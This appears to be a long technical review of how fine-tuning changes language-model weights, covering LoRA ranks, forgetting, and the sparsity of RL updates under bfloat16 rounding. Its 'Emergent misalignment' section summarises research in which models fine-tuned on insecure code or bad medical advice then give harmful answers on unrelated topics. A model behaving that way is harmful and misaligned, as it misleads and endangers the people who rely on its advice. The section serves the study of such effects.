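In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines clarified when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. They compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. In SFT on small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as fast and ended up performing as well as full fine-tuning, provided that it was applied to all the layers and had enough trainable parameters for the amount of data. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, and those with the lowest ranks fell behind soonest.

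The choice of layers to adapt mattered independently of the adapter's size. An adapter on the attention layers alone, with 250 million trainable parameters, did worse than one with 240 million on the MLP layers (which process each token separately).

In RL fine-tuning on mathematics problems, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had expected this after estimating how much information the training supplies. The RL method learns from one score per answer, which is about one bit if answers are marked only right or wrong. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million trainable parameters. Supervised fine-tuning can supply about one bit per token, so a large dataset can contain more information than a small adapter can store.

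This count limits how much a model can learn about which answers earn a reward, but not how much its behaviour changes, because a single bit could determine whether every answer is in English or French.

*Structure Over Scale*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that in RL with moderate batch sizes, raising the adapter's rank past a threshold made performance collapse irrecoverably. It attributes the collapse to the freedom a high-rank adapter gives the optimiser when rewards are rare and all-or-nothing.

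Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went well below rank-1 LoRA. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix (two in the main experiments). Each P is a fixed random matrix, and only the numbers v₁ to v_u are trainable. Many pretrained matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable number.

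A Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after RL that trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes). It is unclear how much the training improved the score, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in its text and 88.2% in a table. The paper's average scores across six mathematics benchmarks are more informative: 40.3 without training, 50.1 with 13 trainable numbers, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

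SFT improved accuracy much less with so few parameters, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same construction to derive guarantees about performance on new problems. These guarantees require an extremely compressed update.

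In TinyLoRA, a single trained number can change weights throughout the model, so the number of changed weights is a very poor measure of how much the model learned. The argument from dense updates tends to conflate the two. A small adapter doesn't show where a skill is located either, because the improved model still does its arithmetic with billions of frozen weights, and the 13 trained numbers specify only what else it needed.

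The same distinction applies to the modularity that developers often attribute to LoRA. *Tina* (2025), which trained small reasoning models with LoRA and RL, points out that users can switch the reasoning behaviour on and off without keeping several copies of the model. This is useful, but users can do the same with any stored weight change, whatever its rank, by adding or subtracting it. Removing an adapter restores the earlier model exactly, including anything the adapter had damaged, so being able to remove it does not show that it affected only reasoning.

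### What unconstrained training finds

A low-rank solution can exist without ordinary training finding it. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. They used singular value decomposition to split the total change to each matrix into ranked directions, then counted how many directions it took to account for 90% of the change's variance. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the count was 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks, and it grew with further training. In one attention matrix, it was about half of the 4,096 possible directions.

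This rules out the simplest form of the reply, that full fine-tuning makes a low-rank change that merely looks complicated. It doesn't show that the behaviour needs all those directions. Biderman and colleagues note that adding faint random noise to a matrix gives a similar profile, and that reconstructing the weights may take a higher rank than doing the task. One could test this by keeping only the strongest directions of the full change and measuring how much of the new skill remains. Their analysis covered only long training on raw code, and they leave open whether shorter fine-tuning on questions and answers produces changes of lower rank.

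The extra directions were useful in that long training. The best LoRA model, at rank 256, solved 22.4% of the programming problems after 20 billion tokens. Full fine-tuning reached nearly the same level after 4 billion and ended at 26.3%. In shorter training on programming questions with answers, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at about 50%, but rank 16 reached only 35.8% after four passes through the data. These results agree with those of Thinking Machines, which also expects LoRA to fall behind when the data exceed its capacity.

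### Forgetting

If low-rank changes were well-separated additions, they should leave the model's other abilities mostly intact. Biderman and colleagues found some support for this. They trained models on programming questions, then tested them on common sense and science. The average score across three tests was 0.509 with rank-64 LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. At rank 256, LoRA learned as much programming as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. In mathematics, though, rank-256 LoRA forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning offered the better balance of learning against forgetting for question-and-answer training.

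Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights differently even when they reach similar scores on the new task. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions of a weight matrix closely resembled those of the pretrained matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions had a low cosine similarity with every direction of the pretrained matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these "intruder dimensions". They appeared in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to 256, but had disappeared by rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics. *VeFA* (2025) also found them in LoRA models across several language tasks, and noted that a layer with few intruder dimensions can still have strong ones.

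Models with more intruders forgot more. Across runs with different learning rates on a smaller model, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.97. To test whether intruders caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened only the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

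This experiment is more informative about modularity than the comparison of ranks. A rank-256 change taught the model mathematics but damaged its general language ability, and part of that damage could be undone while keeping nearly all of the mathematics. The two effects were therefore partly separable in function, although both came from the same training run and the same matrices. Singular directions are only one way to divide a matrix, and a later section covers methods that look for components that more closely match what a network computes.

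LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high learning rates, despite its low rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added new intruder dimensions. LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain the difference by how concentrated the change is. They calculate, for each pretrained matrix, how strong a change in a single direction must be before an intruder appears. Full fine-tuning of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters spread its change over the equivalent of about 345 to 385 directions per matrix, leaving the strongest of them 100 to 200 times too weak to create an intruder. LoRA put a comparable amount of change into at most r directions and often crossed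 the threshold. (Their count is lower than Biderman and colleagues' partly because it gives weak directions less weight, and their training was also much shorter.)

Whether a concentrated change produces an intruder also depends on its direction. In a test with artificial changes of equal overall size, a concentrated change in a generic direction created intruders in every matrix tested, while one aligned with the matrix's existing strongest directions created none. LoRA does not always produce intruders either. At rank 256 with the same settings, 91% of the adapted matrices in a Mistral model had intruders, but none did in OLMo-2. Halving the learning rate for Mistral removed about three quarters of the forgetting without reducing performance on the new task.

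Another result suggests that direction and strength matter more than rank. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly identical forgetting at every rank from 1 to 32 when the directions used by different tasks were close to perpendicular. On real benchmarks the pattern held only approximately, with forgetting varying by 10% to 19% across ranks. The paper attributes the small effect of rank to LoRA's gradients being effectively close to rank 1 whatever the nominal rank.

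### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the clearest evidence that changing a model along a few directions can affect its behaviour broadly. It occurs when fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow area makes it behave harmfully in others. In the original experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the most affected open model from that work was misaligned in 6% of its answers and incoherent in 33%, which made the effect hard to study.

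Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built cleaner examples with three new datasets, including one of bad medical advice. The resulting models were misaligned up to 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. It also appeared with a single rank-1 adapter, which changes one weight matrix by adding a column times a row and leaves every other matrix at its pretrained values. The forum version of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* adds that full fine-tuning also produces the effect.

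The low rank limited the number of directions but not the strength of the change. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a re-examination of whether the phenomenon is robust, follows the earlier work in using α = 256 for the rank-1 adapter, which multiplies its output by 256. Its rank-32 adapters use α = 64, a multiplier of only 2.

A rank-1 change affects only inputs for which a·x is non-zero. Suppose that three kinds of prompt give a layer the inputs (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, −1). An adapter with a = (1, 0, 0) gives a·x = 1 for all three, so it shifts the layer's output by the same amount for every prompt. An adapter with a = (1/3, 2/3, −1/3) gives 1 for the first and 0 for the other two, so it affects only the first kind. Both adapters have rank 1, and the second changes more weights because its row has no zeros, even though it affects fewer kinds of prompt.

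Training on the first kind of prompt alone does not favour the narrow adapter. The gradient with respect to a is parallel to the training input, (1, 1, 0), and an adapter in that direction also responds to the second kind of prompt, with a value of 1, compared with 2 for the first. Inputs in real models also overlap, as GPT-2's token embeddings do. A harmful medical answer shares features with other kinds of answer, so a change learned from medical examples can easily affect them too.

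In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues likewise describe the rank-1 adapter as a single number that multiplies a steering vector, which is a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity. They also found a direction for misalignment in models trained on bad medical advice by subtracting the average activity during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones.

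Emergent misalignment is good evidence for interference, since training on one topic changed behaviour on others. But it doesn't support the claim that dense updates cause the interference, because the effect still occurred when nearly all of the model's matrices stayed fixed.

The result doesn't show that the model lacks modules either, because the definition of a module allows it to act in any number of situations. A radio's volume control affects every programme and is still a separate part. Similarly, a direction that makes answers harmful on many topics could be a module if turning it up or down changed the harmfulness without affecting the model's knowledge or fluency. The misaligned models' 99% coherence is some evidence that fluency survived, though it does not measure knowledge. The result does count against the expectation that modules follow the topics of the training data, with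 medical advice in one part of the model and everything else in others.

The breadth of the effect is disputed. In the comments on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, one reader argued that the misalignment should not count as broad because, although it crosses topics, it stays within the fairly narrow domain of requests for open-ended advice. A reply called this largely a question of definitions. If the reader is right, the adapter changed something like how the model gives advice, which is a narrower function than general harmfulness but still could not be identified by a list of topics.

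## Reinforcement learning that appears to change a small subnetwork

LoRA restricts weight changes to a few directions in advance. RL fine-tuning leaves every weight free to move, yet most seem to end with the values they started with. At face value, this contradicts the premise that training changes nearly every parameter, at least for this stage of training. The few weights that did change may also form a module for the new skill.

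### Counting the weights that change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared publicly released models before and after fine-tuning. They define the sparsity of an update as

sparsity(θ⁰, θ¹) = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n,

where θ⁰ and θ¹ are the weights before and after, n is the number of weights, and ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. If 3 weights out of 10 change, the sparsity is 70%. Two weights count as equal if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁵. This tolerance allows for the limited precision of bfloat16, the 16-bit number format in which all the models store their weights.

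In the main comparison, RL fine-tuning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged across several model families and seven algorithms, including preference methods such as DPO. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, SFT left about 7% of the weights unchanged, and the DPO stage that followed left 81.4% unchanged. In the 70-billion-parameter version, DPO left 95.2% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from a pretrained model without SFT, more than 8,000 steps of RL left 86.0% of the weights unchanged.

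The percentages depend on the tolerance and the model. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the figure falls from 80.8% to 52.5% for one model trained with the RL algorithm PPO but hardly changes for DeepSeek Math 7B. The paper's appendix also lists a model at 53.2%, well below the main range. But the contrast with SFT also appears under a different measure. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which uses an equality test designed for bfloat16, reports that 36% to 92% of weights are unchanged after RL, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

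Mukherjee and colleagues also followed one training run through 21 saved checkpoints. The run used PRIME, an RL method that scores the steps of a model's reasoning. About 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and later returned to their old values, and 20% ended up different. On average, only about 7% changed between consecutive checkpoints. The paper describes the unchanged weights as receiving no gradient update, but comparing stored weights cannot show that their gradients were zero. The next section examines whether rounding hides small changes.

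### Spread through every matrix, at nearly full rank

In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, the changed weights were spread across all layers, with a similar share of entries changed in nearly every weight matrix. The one exception was layer normalisation, a small component that rescales a layer's activity, which hardly changed.

The changes also had nearly full rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum in four models. Mukherjee and colleagues contrast this with LoRA, which restricts updates to low rank. An RL update appears to change few entries but span many directions, much like the diagonal change described earlier.

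However, an update can easily have nearly full rank. If a random 20% of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix change by unrelated amounts, each row contains about 800 changed entries, and the update is almost certain to have full rank. Altaf (2026) makes a similar point with measurements in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. When Altaf counted every direction at least 1% as strong as the strongest one, an SFT update had 97% of full rank and pure noise had 99.6%. On a measure dominated by the strongest direction, the same SFT update was 4.5 times below noise. An update can therefore have a few strong directions and many weak ones, and a simple count treats them equally. Altaf adds that Mukherjee and colleagues do not state what tolerance their count used.

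*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the weak directions matter in on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model provides feedback on every token. As in RL, the updates leave most weights the same and have numerically full rank. Yu and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of directions in each matrix's change, scaled the result up to the size of the original change, and added it to the starting model. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the starting model scored 29.2%, the fully trained model 39.4% and the reconstructed model 41.5%.

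The same treatment of an SFT update reduced the score to 1.7%. So the tail was dispensable in RL but not in SFT, at least in this 1.5-billion-parameter model and with this rescaling. The result also helps reconcile the full-rank finding with the success of rank-1 LoRA in RL, because a change can have full rank even when a small fraction of its directions accounts for the improvement.

### Retraining only the subnetwork

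Mukherjee and colleagues next tested whether training only the changed weights was enough for learning. They fine-tuned a model in full and recorded which weights had changed. Then they repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradients of all the unchanged weights to zero before each update.

The restricted models did at least as well as the fully trained ones. With DPO, the average score on five tests was 41.9 after restricted training and 40.3 after full training. With PRIME, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 72.2% after restricted training and 69.8% after full training. That difference of 12 problems is too small to establish that freezing the other weights helps, but there is no sign in these results that it hurts.

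The restricted and full models also ended with similar weights, with 94.0% matching within the tolerance of 10⁻⁵ in the DPO experiment and 90.5% in the PRIME experiment. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that this goes beyond the lottery ticket hypothesis, the proposal that a network contains small subnetworks able to match its performance when trained alone. Their subnetwork reproduced nearly the same model as well as the same performance.

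Part of the match is automatic, because weights outside the subnetwork barely differ from their starting values in either model. If the full DPO run left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, as in the released Tulu model, then about two thirds of the weights inside the subnetwork matched. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, all the weights matched in both experiments. But two unrelated runs would also match at this tolerance if no weight in either had moved by more than 5 × 10⁻⁵.

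The test also lacked a control that trained a random set of weights of the same size. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) reports RL runs on small Qwen2.5 models that trained only a random 1% of the weights. Nearly all of the 20 random selections matched or exceeded full training on mathematics and a sorting task, though any two selections had almost no weights in common. Performance fell sharply only when fewer than about 0.01% of the weights were trained.

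Adewuyi and colleagues propose an explanation: RL needs to move the model in only a few directions, about 44 by their estimate for the sorting task. If those directions are spread over many weights, almost any large random subset of them can approximate the necessary change. This resembles the reasoning behind intrinsic dimension, where adjusting a short list of numbers, spread at random over the model, was enough for fine-tuning.

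Other experiments found that the choice of weights does matter. Yu and colleagues repeated the retraining test for on-policy distillation and included random subnetworks of equal size. On a mathematics test, accuracy peaked at 35.5% with full training, 35.1% with the identified subnetwork and 32.9% with a random one. The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement. Adewuyi and colleagues raised it a hundredfold when training only 1% of the weights, whereas Yu and colleagues kept the full run's settings. Successful retraining shows only that a subnetwork is sufficient for learning the task, not that the task is localized in those weights.

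### The overlap between runs

If the subnetwork is a stable part of the model, different training runs should find the same one. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the changed weights from pairs of runs that started from the same model. If two runs changed 20% and 30% of the weights independently, 30% of the smaller set would by chance also be in the larger one, and 20% of the larger set would be in the smaller one. The observed overlaps were well above these baselines:

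| What differed between the runs | Share of the smaller set also in the larger (chance) | Share of the larger set also in the smaller (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.6% (36.7%) | 60.5% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 67.1% (36.7%) | 26.7% (14.6%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

Of the two runs with different data, one used a general collection of preferred and rejected answers and the other used answers to mathematics problems. The overlap between the weights they changed was 1.8 times what chance would produce, slightly more than the 1.65 times for two runs that differed only in their random seed. Changing the subject of the training therefore did not noticeably change which weights moved.

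Yu and colleagues found similar overlaps, of about 2.3 to 3.1 times chance, between RL and on-policy distillation, between students of different teachers, and between different sets of training problems. Many of the shared weights started close to zero. In one distilled model, 36.7% of the changed weights in a typical matrix were among the 10% that had been closest to zero at the start. So which weights change depends partly on the starting model. It could also depend on how the weights are stored, because bfloat16 can record finer changes to small numbers than to large ones.

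### Training on the model's own distribution

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on in-distribution data, meaning text close to what the model would already produce. They reason that learning from an answer requires little change when the model already gives that answer a high probability. RL often meets this condition because the model generates its own training answers. Preference methods such as DPO can meet it if the model has first gone through SFT on similar data. Ordinary SFT, by contrast, usually trains the model on text written by someone else.

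This account predicts that SFT on familiar data will be sparse and that a preference method on unfamiliar data will be dense. The models they examined fit both predictions:

| Training | Data close to the model's own outputs | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own selected answers (Qwen2.5-Math 7B) | Yes | 91.2% |
| Repeated rounds of such SFT (Qwen2.5-Math 7B) | Yes | 69.4% |
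| DPO (Tulu 3 8B) | Yes | 81.4% |
| Ordinary SFT (Llama 3.1 8B) | No | 6.8% |
| DPO (Zephyr 7B) | No | about 7% |

The dividing line is therefore not simply between RL and SFT. However, the comparison is confounded because some rows come from released models whose training differed in other ways. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that several factors may interact.

They found little support for other explanations. Many RL methods penalise the model for moving its output probabilities away from the starting model's, and also limit the size of each gradient. Training left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with these restraints and 68.8% without them. Longer training made the PRIME update denser, but the share of unchanged weights levelled off at around 80%.

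On-policy distillation provides a more controlled test. Like RL, it trains on the model's own answers, but like SFT, it provides information about every token. Yu and colleagues used the same teacher to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways. Distillation on the model's own answers left 83.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT on fixed data left 26.6% unchanged. Sparse updates therefore don't require scarce rewards.

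Training on the model's own answers does not guarantee sparsity either. In JustRL, an RL-trained version of the same model, only 34.7% of the weights were unchanged, and the total change was unusually large, at 0.50% of the size of the original weights. In DeepScaleR, another RL-trained version, 77.9% of the weights were unchanged and the total change was 0.07%. Across the 13 pairs of models that Yu and colleagues compared, a smaller total change almost always went with a higher share of unchanged weights. In-distribution data may therefore produce sparsity mostly by keeping the total change small, so that more of the changes to individual weights fall below a fixed threshold.

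A follow-up with two of the original authors tries to explain why so many gradients are small. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, use the Fisher information of a weight,

F_i = average of (∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²,

where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y for prompt x, and the average is over answers that the model itself generates. F_i is large if a small change to weight i strongly affects the probabilities of the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that

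|g_i| ≤ (scale of the training signal) × √F_i,

where g_i is the expected gradient for that weight. For RL, the scale of the signal is the typical spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. A weight with a small F_i must then have a small expected gradient, whatever the reward.

F_i is small when changing the weight shifts the scores of the likely next tokens by similar amounts, because this barely changes their relative probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "She drank a cup of", which could continue with "tea" or "coffee". A weight that makes the model favour drinks in general would hardly affect the choice between them. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average Fisher information was 16% of what it would have been if every token in the vocabulary had counted equally, and it fell to 4% after 1,000 steps of RL.

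They then chose the weights with the highest F_i before any training and froze the rest. Training only 0.1% of the weights produced 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% produced 99%. Random sets of the same size did substantially worse.

The bound applies to the gradient in a single step, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the accumulated change also depends on the optimiser. Under Adam, a weight with a small gradient can still move a long way. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that RL with a common variant of Adam changed about 8% to 13% of the weights in the Qwen3 models they tested. With plain gradient descent at a much larger learning rate, it changed between 0.02% and 0.46% of the weights across all their experiments, again spread over all the layers. Plain gradient descent gave about the same accuracy or better. On six mathematics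 and science tests, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8% with it and 55.6% with Adam. The number of weights that change therefore does not depend on the skill alone, since the same improvement can involve many weights or very few.

### What a sparse subnetwork would mean for modules

Even if the counts are right, the word "subnetwork" suggests more unity than the evidence supports. Mukherjee and colleagues identified the subnetwork by which weights changed during RL, not by what those weights do, and the weights are scattered through nearly every matrix. Resetting them to their old values would undo the RL training, including any side effects, just as removing a LoRA adapter undoes the training stored in it.

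Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a dense network is still dense after a sparse update. The unchanged weights are still used to compute every answer, and they got their values during pretraining, when the updates were dense. Sparse updates during RL are therefore weak evidence about how pretraining arranged the model's abilities.

Training on mathematics and training on general preferences changed sets of weights that overlapped about as much, relative to chance, as the sets changed by two runs on the same data. This is evidence against the idea that each skill has its own weights, because in that case the two kinds of training should change different weights. Narrower skills could still have more specialised weights, since this is only one comparison between two broad datasets. But the result makes it unlikely that someone could locate a skill from the list of weights that changed.

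Shared weights are compatible with functional modularity, as in the two-weight model, because two runs can move the same weights in unrelated directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of merging RL-trained models, reports that the updates of two such models are nearly at right angles in almost every layer, much like the RL updates for different tasks that Zhu and colleagues measured. Those updates were also sparse, with only about 20% of weights moving by more than 10⁻⁵, compared with 93% under SFT. *Sparsity Curse* concludes that the models reinforce different circuits for the same task, but the angles don't establish this because they could arise by chance in any large model.

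The number of weights changed could still matter if changing fewer protected a model's other abilities. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse updates may explain why RL preserves those abilities better than SFT does. But RL also makes smaller changes overall, which could explain the difference instead, and in the two-weight model the sparse step disturbed behaviour B while the dense one did not. Comparing the runs with Adam and with plain gradient descent could help separate these explanations, because they reached similar accuracy but plain gradient descent changed far fewer weights. If sparsity itself protects other abilities, the models trained with plain gradient descent should forget less, even after allowing for the total size of the change.

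## Whether the sparsity is real or a product of rounding

The counts of unchanged weights after RL fine-tuning come from comparing weights stored in bfloat16. This format cannot record very small changes, so a weight that looks unchanged may have moved slightly at every step. If so, RL fits the premise that training changes nearly every parameter, and the "subnetwork" is only the set of weights that changed enough for bfloat16 to record.

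### How bfloat16 hides a change

bfloat16 uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its scale and seven for its digits. Seven bits distinguish 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values are wider for larger numbers. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, and the closest available values are 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014. A weight of 0.02 therefore rounds to 0.02002. For it to round to 0.02014 instead, it must pass the halfway point, 0.02008, which takes a rise of about 0.00008.

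Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, use the rule of thumb that a change must exceed about 1/256 of a weight to register, which also gives 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical learning rate for RL is 0.000003, and Adam usually moves a weight by about the learning rate in each step, so the change needed is about 26 times a typical step. They prove that with Adam's default settings and no weight decay, a step cannot exceed ten times the learning rate. Even a step that large, 0.00003, would not register on a weight of 0.02. In the five models they examined, at least 94.8% of the weights were larger than 0.00077, the size at which a typical step is just big enough to register.

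Whether a change too small for bfloat16 is lost depends on the training software. Mixed-precision training, the standard method, keeps a master copy of every weight in float32, a 32-bit format, and rounds it to bfloat16 for the model's computations. Float32 values near 0.02 are about 0.000000002 apart, so the master copy records every step. After about 27 upward steps, the rounded weight moves to the next bfloat16 value.

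Some software keeps only the bfloat16 weights. A weight of 0.02002 then rounds back to 0.02002 after each step, so 27 such steps leave it unchanged. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, makes this point in its title.

### The float32 test

If rounding creates the zeros, they should disappear in a higher-precision format. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their RL training in float32. The models performed identically to those trained in bfloat16, but the updates were no longer sparse. The updates from every training method they compared, including SFT, had full rank. The paper describes the test in a few sentences and gives no percentages.

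The result means that RL does not need sparse updates to reach its usual performance, and that the small changes bfloat16 hides made no measurable difference to how well the models did.

The rounding explanation is compatible with the proposal by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL changes little because it trains on text close to what the model already produces. Their proposal could explain why the changes are small, and rounding explains why so many of them become exactly zero.

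### Where the visible changes fall

*The Path Not Taken* accepts that rounding hides small changes but argues that RL also has a consistent bias towards changing certain weights. It first corrects the measurement used by Mukherjee and colleagues, who counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Neighbouring bfloat16 values below about 0.002 are closer together than that, so a small weight could change and still count as unchanged. The corrected test counts a weight as unchanged only if its old and new values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so only identical values pass.

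The correction can be large. By this test, RL left 53.8% of the weights in DeepScaleR unchanged, compared with the 77.9% that Yu and colleagues counted. But RL still changes fewer weights than SFT, even when both start from the same model. When Qwen3-14B was trained on mathematics, RL left 68.3% of its weights unchanged and SFT left 18.8%.

The paper then compared five RL-trained versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, which differed in their training data and RL algorithms. In a middle layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both. Independent changes would have given an overlap of 37% to 47%. The weights that changed in most runs formed stripes along the rows or columns of a matrix. In a separate run, the stripes were present by step 240 and stayed in place as more weights changed. Llama and Mistral models had similar stripes.

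### The Three-Gate account

To explain this pattern, *The Path Not Taken* proposes a "Three-Gate Theory". Its first part uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is 0 if p and q are identical. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each before training and 0.9 and 0.1 afterwards, the divergence is 0.51 with the old probabilities as p and the new ones as q.

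The three gates are:

1. **Size.** RL reweights answers that the model already produces, so each step changes the output probabilities only slightly. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the matrix form of the Fisher information. A limit on the divergence therefore limits Δ, though only loosely for weights with little Fisher information.
2. **Location.** The structure of the pretrained weights steers this limited change away from the strongest directions of each matrix.
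3. **Precision.** Rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so the bias in location looks like sparsity.

The mathematics behind the second gate shows that a small change cannot rotate a matrix's strongest directions far if they are clearly stronger than the rest. But this is true of any small change, including one from SFT, so it doesn't explain why RL would avoid particular weights.

The evidence for avoidance is that RL changed "principal" weights less often than chance and small weights more often. Principal weights are the largest entries in a matrix after it has been reduced to its strongest directions. Rounding alone could produce much of this pattern, because it hides changes to large weights. When the researchers excluded small weights from the principal set, the overlap with RL's changes fell further, which would also be expected from rounding.

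### The rotation experiment

In a more direct test, the researchers changed the pretrained weights without changing what the model computes. In each attention head, a unit of an attention layer, one matrix produces a list of numbers and a later matrix uses it. They changed the first matrix so that it rotates the list and the second so that it reverses the rotation, which leaves the layer's output exactly the same. They could also renumber the heads without changing the output.

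They applied both changes to layer 20 of Qwen3-4B-Base and only the rotation to layer 25, then trained the model with RL. In those two layers, the overlap between the weights that changed in this run and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance. In the other layers, it stayed high.

*The Path Not Taken* presents this as strong causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained weights produces the bias. The experiment does rule out that RL favours fixed positions in a matrix regardless of the weights there. But it doesn't separate geometry from rounding, because a rotation also changes which individual weights are large, and therefore where bfloat16 rounding hides changes. Renumbering the heads would also move the stripes, even if RL changed the same heads as before.

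The rotated model computed the same function as the original, but RL changed different entries in its matrices. Which weights change therefore depends on the basis, as it did in the two-weight model, so a list of changed weights cannot by itself locate a module, in the sense of a separate part of the function.

The paper also tested whether the favoured weights are better ones to train. It trained selected weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 320 steps and averaged the scores on four mathematics tests:

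| Weights trained | Share of weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% |
| Small weights | 59% | 56.7% |
| Non-principal weights | 50% | 55.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% |
| Principal weights | 50% | 53.8% |

The small and non-principal weights did better than the principal ones, which fits the account. But the best and worst selections are less than three points apart, so the choice of weights had only a modest effect.

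### What changes in a single step

The studies described so far compared models before and after a whole training run. Miahi and Belilovsky compared them before and after each step, because they wanted to reduce the data that computers exchange during RL. One set of machines updates the weights and another uses them to generate answers, so the first set only needs to send the weights whose bfloat16 values have changed.

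They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 400 steps, using four random seeds. Fewer than 1% of gradient entries were exactly zero, whatever the model or learning rate. Yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same in an average step, and more than 98% did in every step. A change too small to alter the rounded weight has no effect on the model's next computation.

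Higher learning rates made the updates denser, as expected if rounding causes the sparsity. The share of unchanged weights also dipped as the learning rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps. But RL became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, so its updates are sparse partly because it works only with small steps.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two copies of the weights in a 30-billion-parameter model. With GRPO, a common RL algorithm, an update changed 99.46% of the float32 master weights but only 0.61% of the bfloat16 ones. The share that changed was 2.43% when the same weights were rounded to float16, which has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, and 0.07% when they were rounded to an 8-bit format. Four other RL settings gave almost the same contrast between float32 and bfloat16, and at least 98% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same in models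 with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

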